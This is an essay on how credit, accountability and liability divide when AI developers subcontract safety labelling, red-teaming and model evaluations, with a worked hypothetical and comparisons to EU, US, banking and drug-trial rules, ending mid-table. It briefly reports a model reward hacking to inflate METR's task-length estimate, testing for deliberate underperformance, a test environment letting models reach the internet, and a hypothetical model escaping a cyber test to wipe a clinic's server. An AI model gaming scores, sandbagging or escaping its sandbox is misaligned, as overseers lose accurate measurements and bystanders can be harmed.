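# Credit and responsibility for AI safety training and evaluation that developers subcontract

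## What developers subcontract, and what it means to have done the work

In AI safety, subcontracting means that a company building an AI model pays or invites other organisations to do part of the work of making the model safe or finding out how safe it is. The developer is the company that has the model trained and releases it under its own name, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A contractor is an outside organisation that the developer engages for part of the work, and a subcontractor is a firm or platform to which the contractor passes some of its share. Builders and clothing brands have long worked through such chains, and people have long argued about who is responsible when a wall collapses. An inspector can take a wall apart, but a trained model is one mass of numbers, and nobody can simply open it and point to the part that one supplier's workers made.

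Developers subcontract both training and evaluation. Safety-relevant training aims to change how a model handles harmful, deceptive or dangerous behaviour, and includes making the data and tasks used to train it. For example, this could mean changing whether the model explains how to make a poison, and whether it refuses a harmless question about household bleach. Evaluation tests what the model can do and what it will do.

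### How training uses people's work

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is not the same as learning to be helpful or safe. Developers then use human judgement to train it to be both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is one of the fullest published accounts of this process, though now an old one. It describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 people for the work through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data company. The paper calls them "contractors" and "labellers". The second term is less confusing, because they were individuals and not firms.

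The labellers began by writing example answers. They covered about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had written themselves, and OpenAI trained its existing model GPT-3 to imitate them. Then they ranked answers that the model had produced, between four and nine for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one sitting yielded anything from 6 to 36 judgements that one answer was better than another. Such records are preference data. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). For each pair, training pushes down the quantity

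−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the answer the labeller preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the preferred answer scores well above its rival. In the last stage the model answered about 31,000 more prompts with no labeller looking on. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning moved the model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that had learned from the examples. A labeller's ranking therefore reaches the finished model only by way of the reward model, blended with everyone else's.

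In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave, and the prompts that succeed can become test questions or training examples. OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, according to its submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

The other kind is the training task with automatic scoring. Code suits it well because a program can check whether other code compiles and prints what it should, so the model can learn by trial and error. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on the people who train AI, describes how developers instead paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down in detail what makes a piece of work good. One worker in the report, Katya, joined several hundred others who invented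 questions a user might ask, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. Nobody told her whose model it was for. Criteria for refusals could work the same way, with one point for declining the dangerous part of a request and another for answering the harmless part.

### What an evaluation consists of

Designing an evaluation comes well before anyone runs the model. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, start from the decision that the result will inform, such as whether to release a model. The designer then works out who might use the system to do harm and how, identifies the capability that would make the difference to that person, and sets the level at which it becomes dangerous. Their example is a programmer with no security background who works at a critical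 infrastructure site and attacks it from the inside. The attacker can already program, so the evaluation tests the ability to move from one machine to the next within the network rather than ordinary programming skill. The threshold they choose is code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time.

The evaluation environment is the set of computers, network, tools and fictional scenario in which the model acts. Irregular, the security firm where Gekker and colleagues wrote their paper when it was called Pattern Labs, says it supplies a goal, details of the environment, and instructions for using tools such as a command line for a cyber test. The model receives these in a text called the prompt. It gets a limited number of turns, and one complete attempt is called a run. Many of Irregular's tests can be scored without human judgment. Its staff hide a random string, the "flag", somewhere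 in the environment, and the run succeeds if the flag appears in a command, in the command's output or in what the model writes.

The harness is the software that feeds the model prompts, connects it to tools and tracks its progress. The choice of harness and the budget for each run can change the result considerably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%.

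After a test is run, someone must still interpret the score. METR, a nonprofit, estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a human. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had scored points through a shortcut without doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate from the same runs fell to about 6 hours. Whoever decided which runs to disqualify therefore shaped the finding at least as much as whoever carried them out.

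### Who does this work now

Many companies supply training data, and their businesses overlap. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as labour middlemen who find skilled people to work on models for clients such as OpenAI and Meta. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* adds Scale AI, Turing, Invisible and Appen. The workers are no longer mainly generalists. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake and Mercor use lawyers, doctors and holders of doctorates to grade models' answers. Mercor told reporters that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网. Recruiting can involve another company as well. Katya first heard of the work through an advertisement from Crossing Hurdles, which led to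 Mercor's page.

Which developers buy from which vendors is less certain. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, written for investors, says Surge began working for OpenAI in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022, and has since won contracts with almost every leading developer. Careerflow's *Who Leads the Human Data Market?*, a vendor's blog post and therefore weak evidence, claims that Anthropic uses more than a dozen firms that build training environments, while OpenAI is building a large team of its own but still buys from Surge, Mercor and Handshake. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* repeats that figure but warns that it does not separate training environments from other spending. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI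 Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is planning an Asian office with Chinese developers in mind.

The market figures don't show how much of this work is for safety, and one set of comparisons may teach a model both better prose and better refusals. But some of it is clearly safety work, by one developer's own account. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. ConductAtlas, a site that collects such clauses, quotes the statement that workers from outside platforms help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The statement doesn't name the platforms.

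Developers are more willing to name their evaluators. A third-party evaluator is any organisation other than the developer, paid or unpaid, that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of virology. Apollo tests for deception, including deliberate underperformance. Irregular runs cyber tests. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration in one of Irregular's environments had let models reach the public internet.

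These organisations do different kinds of work. Some assess a model with their own methods and reach their own conclusions. Others review a test that the developer has run. Individual experts try the model on problems from their own field and fill in a survey. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly distinguishes between confirming a developer's result, by repeating the test or reviewing its method, and testing the same claim by other means. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, but some decline.

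### Five roles in one piece of work

"They did the safety testing" can mean different things, because each piece of the work, such as a batch of data or a test, involves five roles. Somebody commissions it, by deciding that it should happen and engaging people to do it. Somebody specifies it, by writing the guidelines, the prompt or the scoring rule. Somebody performs it, and somebody checks the result. Finally, somebody decides whether to train on the result, discard it or publish it, and whether to release the model. An organisation can hold more than one of these roles, or share a role with other organisations.

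InstructGPT shows why specifying and performing need separate entries. The labellers did the ranking, but OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, and Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the model took on the researchers' preferences as well as the labellers'. During training, the instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so a labeller who ranked a useful answer to a nasty request above a polite refusal was following them. InstructGPT also hedged too much, and the researchers suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

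Checking was less thorough. The researchers screened applicants, in part by comparing their rankings with the researchers' own, but to save money they assigned most comparisons to only one labeller each, and labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The labellers also judged the main evaluation, so people who had helped to train the model were marking it. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of cases. OpenAI recognised the problem and hired a second group who had produced no training data, and their preferences were much the same.

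In evaluation, the roles can be reversed, with the developer doing the work and outsiders checking it. OpenAI itself retrained gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and asked outsiders to review the method. OpenAI then decided which of their recommendations to adopt and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. The developer and the outside evaluator can also share the job of specifying the work. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the harmful requests, while the institute's experts devised the attack and built a harness to carry it out.

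In a hypothetical case, developer D wants its next model to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. It hires contractor V to supply 50,000 preference comparisons on refusals. V's own workers make 20,000 of them, and V passes the other 30,000 to subcontractor W. D also hires evaluator E to test whether the model can break into computers. E carries out 200 runs in its own environment, using a prompt that D wrote.

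| Role | 50,000 comparisons on refusals | 200 cyber test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | D orders them from V; V orders 30,000 of them from W | D engages E |
| Specifying | D writes the guideline on good refusals; V turns it into task instructions for its own workers and W's | D writes the prompt; E designs the environment and the scoring rule |
| Performing | V's workers make 20,000, W's workers 30,000 | E runs the model 200 times |
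| Checking | V checks a sample of W's work; D checks a sample of the whole delivery | E reads the runs for shortcuts and breakdowns; D looks over E's draft for errors |
| Deciding | D chooses which comparisons to train on and whether to release the model | E decides what it concludes; D decides whether to release the model and what the system card includes |

D has a part in every row except the 50,000 comparisons. W made 60% of those comparisons and has no part in any other row.

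### Four questions that are easy to run together

Suppose D's finished model will not tell people how to store bleach. D's engineers go back through the data and find that, across thousands of comparisons, W's workers chose the refusal whenever a question mentioned a chemical. They also find that D's guideline had a sentence about household products, which V left out of its instructions to W.

An attribution states which organisation performed which step. It is a matter of fact, and good records settle it. In this case, W's workers made the comparisons, V dropped the sentence, and D's check missed the result. A developer can publish an attribution, and OpenAI once published a fairly detailed one. *WebGPT* (2021), its paper on a model that answers questions using a web browser, reports that 10 freelancers hired through Upwork provided about 25% of the data and 46 workers at Surge AI provided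 about 75%, with the five most productive people providing around half of the total.

Credit is a judgement of merit, and such percentages do not settle it. Five people may write half of a dataset because they are the best at it, or only because they put in the most hours. Credit also depends on convention. The InstructGPT paper lists 20 authors and names the labellers in the acknowledgements, as people "without whom this work would not have been possible". In the bleach case, W's workers could fairly claim credit for careful work because they followed their instructions, even though doing so made the model worse.

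Accountability is the duty to explain a piece of work and correct its errors. The organisation best placed to explain an error may not be able to correct it. V knows why the sentence went missing, but only D can retrain the model. W can redo 30,000 comparisons if somebody pays for them and sends the right instructions.

Liability is a legal duty to pay damages or bear a penalty, and it depends on statutes, contracts and courts. A company can be liable without having made a mistake itself, and plenty of bad work makes nobody liable because it breaks no law and causes no loss that a court would recognise. Somebody who mixes bleach with the wrong cleaner after the model refused to help has probably never heard of V or W.

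Credit, the duty to explain, and liability can also separate in the cyber test. Suppose the model finds the flag in 3 of the 200 runs, a rate of 1.5%, and D's prompt never mentioned a tool that E had installed and the task more or less required. E performed every run and deserves credit for a sound environment, but D's prompt accounts for much of the low rate. D should explain the omission. If E reported the rate without mentioning the omission, E should explain why. There may be no liability unless someone relied on the 1.5% figure and came to harm.

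## The view that the developer answers for everything done in its name

On one view, D should explain whatever went wrong, correct it, and pay for any damage, because V, W and E all did their work for D. This view starts from the fact that D's name is on the model, so the person who mixed bleach with the wrong cleaner will at least have heard of D.

The case for this view rests on what D decides. D chose V when it could have chosen another firm, and it set the price and the deadline, which limit how careful V can be. When OpenAI saved money on InstructGPT by giving most comparisons to a single labeller, that labeller could not provide a second opinion, however diligent they were. A faulty batch of comparisons hurts nobody until D trains on it and releases the model, and D can test the model for needless refusals before release. D also keeps the profit if the model sells, while V gets only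 its fee.

A practical argument also supports this view. To sue W, the injured person would have to discover that W exists, then prove that its workers' comparisons changed the answer. That would be hard, because the reward model blended those comparisons with everyone else's and D holds most of the records. A rule that makes the victim sue whichever firm was at fault may therefore leave the victim without compensation. This is a good reason for D to pay first, though D might still be entitled to recover the money from V afterwards.

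The argument from release is much weaker for evaluations. An accident in E's test could damage a stranger's computer months before D releases the model, or even if D never releases it. D's part in that accident is its decision to give E the model, and the terms on which it did so.

### How statutes pick out the developer

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have written something like this view into their definitions. The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for a model on the "provider". According to the text of Article 3(3) in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider either develops a model or "has an AI system or a general-purpose AI model developed", and then markets it "under its own name or trademark". The second route matters most for subcontracting, because a company that outsourced all the engineering would still be the provider.

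In July 2025 the Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which apply to models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) gives an example from them in which Entity B develops a model for Entity A, and A remains the provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, anything the original provider later does to the model, or others do on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. So if D sent V the model itself to fine-tune, it would still be D's model.

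Outsiders who modify a model for their own purposes face a different test. They become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model that took 3 × 10²⁵. Even then, they answer only for the modification.

The guidelines do not bind the courts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, with fines possible from 2 August 2026. The FAQ also lists evaluating the model and trying to make it misbehave among the duties of providers of the most capable models. So when D hires E, D is paying for help with its own duty.

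The phrase about marketing ties the definition more closely to the seller than to the maker. Orrick notes that if a company develops a model and clearly excludes its distribution in the EU, a firm that builds it into a product for Europeans may become the provider instead. The definition also fits poorly with the period before release, when much of the outside testing happens and nobody has yet put the model on the market. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends, but Orrick found little in the guidelines on how the other duties apply during development.

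California's definition of a developer depends on who trained the model or initiated its training, not on whose brand it carries. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports that SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA's public archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. D qualifies because it initiated the training, even if another company did all the computing. On a literal reading, that company might also qualify because it "trained" the model, so one model could have two developers. V only supplied data and E only ran tests, so neither seems to qualify.

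SB 53's definition of "deploy" also excludes giving a third party the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. So D's sending its model to E does not trigger the duties that come with deployment, including the public report on the model.

One rule in SB 53 can make D answerable for someone else's result because D fits the law's definition of a frontier developer. The rule bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which means roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose D's system card cites E's 1.5% success rate as evidence that the model could not carry out a cyberattack on that scale, but omits the flaw in the prompt. The statement is D's, regardless of who carried out the 200 runs. SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith,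 but that excuse looks weak here because D wrote the faulty prompt. If E had made the mistake and hidden it, D might well escape liability, and the rule would not apply to E because E is not a frontier developer. A false figure about a dangerous capability could then appear in a system card with nobody liable for it under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act nearly copies California's law. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment as introduced, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions of a frontier developer and of deploying. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whereas California's is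 $1 million for each violation. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million are subject to them.

The New York Act stops well short of making the developer answer for everything. It gives injured people no right to sue for a violation, and it leaves a large developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. State officials will contact D, but the Act leaves open who pays the victim. Both states keep existing legal duties and remedies in place, so a victim would have to rely on those.

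The EU comes closer to making the developer answerable to victims as well as regulators. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A company counts as the manufacturer if it has a product made or puts its name on it as the maker. An injured consumer must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but need not show that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer. It is unclear whether 30,000 comparisons would count as a component of a model.

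### When hiring a contractor shifts liability

Tort law, which compensates people for injuries outside any contract, starts from the opposite position. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of court-made rules that many American judges follow, gives the ordinary rule that someone who hires an independent contractor is not liable for physical harm caused by the contractor's carelessness. An independent contractor decides for itself how to do the job. It is usually better able than its customer to prevent accidents, and it can buy insurance and include the cost in its price. If a careless engineer at E lets a test damage a stranger's machine, the stranger would normally sue E.

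D would still be liable for its own carelessness, such as hiring an incompetent firm or giving it dangerous instructions. The more relevant exceptions make the customer liable even when it has done nothing wrong.

The first is the non-delegable duty. A person with such a duty may hire a contractor to do the work but is still liable if the contractor does it badly. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had worked on them negligently, and her car hit another. The Supreme Court of California held her liable, although she had not been careless, because she could not transfer her duty to keep the brakes in working order to the mechanic.

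The other exception concerns work that is dangerous by its nature. An English firm hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema. They lit magnesium flash powder too close to the curtain and started a fire. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), the Court of Appeal held the firm liable to the cinema's owners because it had commissioned work that carried a special danger of fire.

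Courts have not settled whether this exception covers testing a model with its safeguards off, but it arguably could. Evaluators have a sensible reason to run such tests, because they learn little about whether a model can break into a computer if it keeps refusing to try. But once the refusals are gone, much of the protection for other people's computers comes from isolating the evaluation environment. D knows this when it commissions the test. Sealing the environment is the precaution this danger calls for, so failing to seal it differs from an ordinary accident, such as one of E's staff knocking over a cyclist on the way to the office. The danger is plausible, since a misconfiguration in one of Irregular's environments let models reach the public internet.

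The reply is that a properly isolated test is quite safe. In *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008), the Court of Appeal in England confined the exception to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. A model on a disconnected computer would not meet that standard. The *Restatement* is more favourable to the victim because it applies to work that carries a special risk unless somebody takes special precautions, which describes the test rather well. But its rule covers only physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to property. An escaped cyber test seems most likely to cause losses such as a stolen customer list or a day without a website, which may not count.

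It would be easier to argue that D has a non-delegable duty if a statute already required D to evaluate the model safely. The AI Act's duty to evaluate is the nearest candidate, but a duty owed to a regulator does not automatically give a bystander a claim for damages. I therefore think the argument that D should pay for E's accident is reasonable but not established law.

### What banks remain responsible for

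Banks depend on outside technology much as developers depend on outside data, and an EU rule for banks closely matches this view. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank that uses an outside technology supplier remains fully responsible at all times for meeting its own obligations under DORA and financial services law, even when the supplier is at fault for a breach.

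DORA also sets out how the bank must meet that responsibility. The bank must assess a supplier before signing and keep a register of its technology contracts. For important functions, it also needs a right to inspect the supplier and a plan for ending the arrangement. The American AI statutes require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but contain no comparable list of what D must demand from V or be able to inspect at W.

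DORA provides for a test much like E's cyber test. Supervisors require certain financial firms to have skilled testers attack their live systems, normally at least every three years. The firm must control the risk of damage and disruption, and outside testers must carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

The comparison with banks has limits. A bank's responsibility under DORA is mainly to its supervisors, and a customer who has lost money must usually rely on other law. Lawmakers also did not think it enough to hold the bank responsible, so European supervisors oversee the most critical technology suppliers directly. A rule that a company answers for everything its suppliers do can therefore coexist with duties on those suppliers.

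### What D would have to answer for

The bleach case is easy on this view. D must explain why its model refuses harmless questions, pay for new comparisons with the missing sentence restored to the instructions, and retrain. Telling the public that a supplier left the sentence out isn't enough. D would have much to answer for even on a narrower view, because its own check missed the mistake across thousands of comparisons.

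A harder case comes from the cyber test. Suppose D tells E to keep the environment off the internet, and E confirms in writing that it has. But one of E's engineers has left a connection open, and during one of the 200 runs the model escapes and wipes a server at a small clinic, which spends $300,000 on repairs. D chose a competent evaluator, gave the right instruction and asked for confirmation. Under this view D must still pay, whereas under the ordinary tort rule the clinic must claim against E.

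The argument that D is the only party an outsider can find is also weak here. The clinic's logs would probably show traffic from E's computers, so the clinic might find E long before it learned whose model was running. The remaining reasons for making D pay are that it wanted the test, benefits from it and can probably afford the bill. These are weaker than the reasons in the bleach case.

None of this gives D credit for other people's work. D's choice of contractor, its profit and its famous name may all be reasons for it to bear a loss, but they aren't evidence that its staff did the work well. If W's comparisons were good, W's workers still deserve the credit, and D can fail to acknowledge them adequately even if it accepts all the blame.

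### If D pays, why should V be careful?

Critics can fairly object that this view rewards carelessness. V knows its own instructions better than anyone, but it saves money by not checking them if D pays for every mistake.

Suppose a second reading of the instructions would cost V $5,000 and cut the chance of a faulty batch from 10% to 2%. A faulty batch costs D $200,000 in retraining and claims. The reading prevents an expected loss of 0.08 × $200,000, or $16,000, and is well worth doing. But V bears none of the loss, so it skips the reading.

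The usual reply is that D can pay the victim and then recover the money, either through an indemnity (a promise in the contract to reimburse it) or through recourse (a claim against whoever was really at fault). In the cinema case, the firm paid the owners for the fire, then sued the photographers to recover the money and won. With a full indemnity, V faces the whole $16,000 and pays for the second reading.

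The reply works only to the extent that the loss can be recovered from the firm at fault. If the contract caps V's indemnity at $50,000, V's expected saving from the reading is 0.08 × $50,000, or $4,000, which is less than the reading costs, so V goes back to skipping it. A small subcontractor like W may have no assets worth pursuing, and because D has no contract with W, D would have to recover from V, and V from W. Insurance, which DORA requires for testers, helps, but an insurer that charges careful and careless firms the same premium again leaves V with little financial reason to be careful. D can also stop buying from V, which may worry V more than a lawsuit. On balance, the objection is a reason to write better contracts but does little to show that the victim should have to pursue V.

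### Can E stay independent?

The second objection is more serious. If the developer must answer for everything an evaluator does, it will want to control the evaluator's work, and an evaluator under the developer's control is not much use to anyone who wants an independent opinion.

However, a party can be answerable for work it does not control. In *Maloney v. Rath*, the court held the driver liable although she had not supervised the mechanic. D can also require some precautions without interfering with E's judgement about which tasks to set or which runs to disqualify. It can demand proof before the first run that the environment is sealed, a person on call to stop the test, and immediate notice if anything gets out.

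This reply handles accidents well but findings less well. If E wrongly reports that the model is harmless and D releases it, D should answer for the release, since it made that decision and could have asked for more evidence. But if D must also answer for E's conclusion, D has a strong reason to edit E's draft. The conclusion is worth having only if E is free to reach one that D dislikes, and E can hardly claim that freedom while leaving D to answer for E's mistakes. So E has to answer at least for the finding itself.

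## The view that each organisation answers for the steps it performed

If E must answer for its own finding, perhaps V should answer for its instructions and W for its comparisons. On this view, each organisation explains and corrects the steps it performed, pays for the damage those steps cause where the law allows, and takes the credit when they go well. D would still answer for writing the guideline and the prompt, checking the delivery and releasing the model.

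The best argument for this view is that whoever does a step knows the most about it. V had both D's guideline and its own instructions, so anyone at V could have compared them and seen that a sentence was missing. D saw only the finished comparisons, and its engineers had no reason to suspect the instructions until thousands of comparisons leaned the same way. If V pays for faulty batches, it has a reason to buy the $5,000 second reading even if D never thinks of it.

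When only the developer's name is on a product, others also can't tell which suppliers do good work. Suppose V sells refusal data to four developers and gives its workers the same faulty instructions on all four jobs. If each developer answers publicly for its own model and never mentions V, each has to find the fault for itself, and V's more careful rivals gain nothing from their care. This could well happen, since Contrary Research claims that Surge has won contracts with almost every leading developer. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how a fault in one supplier's system can reach everyone who builds on it, and how they often cannot tell where it started.

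### The problem of many hands

Political theorists debated this question about governments long before it came up about AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson asked whom to blame for a decision that many officials had shaped, known as the problem of many hands. He thought that people distort what responsibility means when they blame whoever is at the top or the whole group, as they usually do. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they could have acted otherwise.

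Thompson set out these two tests more fully in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). A person normally causes an outcome if it would not have happened without them. "Someone else would have done it" is no excuse, because everyone involved could say the same and nobody would be left to blame. Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and an executive can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake if mistakes of that kind were likely. Having few options doesn't remove responsibility, but it limits what anyone can fairly demand. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. "The model refuses too much" could be almost anyone's doing, but "the workers never saw the sentence about household products" can be traced directly to V.

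Thompson wrote mainly about individuals, but the tests work reasonably well for firms. W's workers produced the bad comparisons, but they had never seen D's guideline and had no reason to doubt their instructions. V could have copied the sentence. If D's deadline left no time for checking, V could at least have warned D. D didn't know about the omission, but sentences often go missing when one firm rewrites another's document, so D should have expected something like it. V and D are therefore to blame, and W is not.

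Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), where she discussed the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She identified four barriers to accountability: many hands, the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies' practice of claiming ownership of a program while denying liability for it. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that machine learning raises new difficulties with all four. A developer that kept all the profit from V's data and passed on all the blame would come close to the practice Nissenbaum criticised in software companies.

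Cobbe and colleagues want regulators to look at who controls each part of the work. They point out that some contributors hardly affect the outcome, the rest affect it unequally, and usually nobody controls the whole chain. Their main example is a small company that builds an app on a large company's model, so the supplier has most of the power. Between D and V, the customer, D, more often has most of the power, because it can usually replace V more easily than V can replace it. D also sets the guideline, the price and the deadline, so assigning responsibility according to control would leave D with a large share.

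The problem of many hands has led other scholars to the opposite conclusion. According to a review of the Cobbe paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, some have argued for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless.

The two approaches can work together, as they did after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed 11 people. According to Thompson, the government held BP responsible for managing the clean-up and compensating victims, while a national commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. In 2014 a federal judge put 67% of the fault on BP, 30% on Transocean and 3% on Halliburton, although Halliburton had done the cementing that failed to seal the well. Victims could claim from BP without waiting for those percentages. But the percentages took more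 than four years to work out, even though investigators had studied the accident far more closely than anyone is likely to study a batch of comparisons.

### How drug trials divide the duties

American drug trials have a rule of this kind in section 312.52 of eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), the government's online text of the regulations on testing new drugs. A sponsor is the company or person that initiates a trial and takes responsibility for it. A contract research organisation is an independent contractor that takes on one or more of the sponsor's duties, such as designing or monitoring the study.

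The sponsor may hand over any or all of its duties, but must do so in writing. If it hands over only some, the document must describe each one, and any duty the document leaves out stays with the sponsor. The contractor must follow the regulations for every duty it has accepted. If it fails to, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take the same action against it as against a sponsor. The sponsor's application to the FDA to run the trial must also name the contractor, identify the study and list the duties transferred.

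Suppose a sponsor transfers the monitoring of hospitals to a contractor but forgets to list reporting side effects to the FDA among the transferred duties. A hospital reports a dangerous reaction, the contractor files the report away, and nobody tells the FDA. The contractor may have monitored badly, but the sponsor still had the duty to tell the FDA.

The transfer changes who answers to the regulator, but the sponsor may still have to pay an injured patient. In FDAnews' *Sponsors' Delegation Won't Transfer Liability to CROs*, Elaine Tseng, a lawyer at King & Spalding, warns that sponsors cannot transfer their potential liability by delegating duties to a contractor.

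The rule has two weaknesses. A sponsor that transfers all its duties can do so in one general statement that doesn't list them. The rule also doesn't mention subcontractors. It defines a contract research organisation as a contractor with the sponsor, so a firm in W's position seems to fall outside it, and the contractor that hired the firm would presumably still be responsible. ICH E6, the international guideline for clinical trials, partly addresses both problems. Under it, the sponsor keeps ultimate responsibility for the quality of the trial data and, since 2016, should also oversee work that a contractor subcontracts.

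### What laboratories and suppliers must disclose

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard that testing laboratories follow to become accredited, has a rule that would suit E. A laboratory that wants to send part of a job elsewhere must tell the customer which part and get their approval. Its report must clearly identify any results that came from an outside provider. The laboratory remains responsible for everything in the report except information supplied by the customer. It must identify that information too, and add a disclaimer if the information could affect the validity of the results.

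D, E's customer, supplied the prompt. Under this standard, E's report on the 3 successes in 200 runs would have to state that D wrote the prompt and that the prompt could have affected the result. Readers would then be less likely to treat the 1.5% success rate as a measure of the model alone. E would still be responsible for the environment and for how it interpreted the runs. No law requires E to follow the standard, but D could ask for it in the contract, or E could adopt it voluntarily.

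The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to help the provider, the company that markets a system under its own name, but the provider remains responsible for the system. Article 25 covers high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets a loan. The provider must have a written agreement with each firm that supplies tools, services, components or processes for the system, setting out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act's introduction mentions training and testing among these services. But if a bank builds loan software on D's model, the bank may be the provider and D the supplier. It is then doubtful whether the article extends back to V.

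An earlier draft of Article 25 also shows what can go wrong when a law gives duties to the wrong party. Under that draft, a customer that used an AI system for a new, high-risk purpose could take over the duties concerning the system's training and testing. Cobbe and colleagues objected that the customer could not fulfil these duties, while the company that controlled the model would have none. The final text partly meets this objection by requiring the original provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

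Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), a component maker can be held liable alongside the manufacturer if its defective component made the whole product defective and the manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. The component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions.

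Read literally, that defence would not protect W, the one firm in the chain that did nothing wrong, because the instructions W followed came from V, and D's guideline was correct. A court might treat V's instructions as if they were D's, but this is uncertain. W may never need the defence, since under the directive's introduction information is not a product, and a file of preferences looks very much like information. However, the directive counts intangible items as components. E is unlikely to count as a component maker, because nothing from its test goes into the model.

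### A transfer record for D's model

A transfer record is a written list of the duties one organisation has handed to another. D could adopt the drug rule and attach a record to each of its contracts. D would keep any duty that wasn't listed. The records for the refusal data and the cyber test might look like this.

| Duty | Transfer | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Write the guideline on refusals | Kept by D | D |
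| Turn the guideline into instructions, leaving nothing out | D to V | V |
| Make 20,000 comparisons as instructed | D to V | V |
| Make 30,000 comparisons as instructed | D to V, then V to W | W for following the instructions; V for choosing W and checking a sample |
| Compare V's instructions with the guideline | Not listed | D |
| Write the prompt for the cyber test | Kept by D | D |
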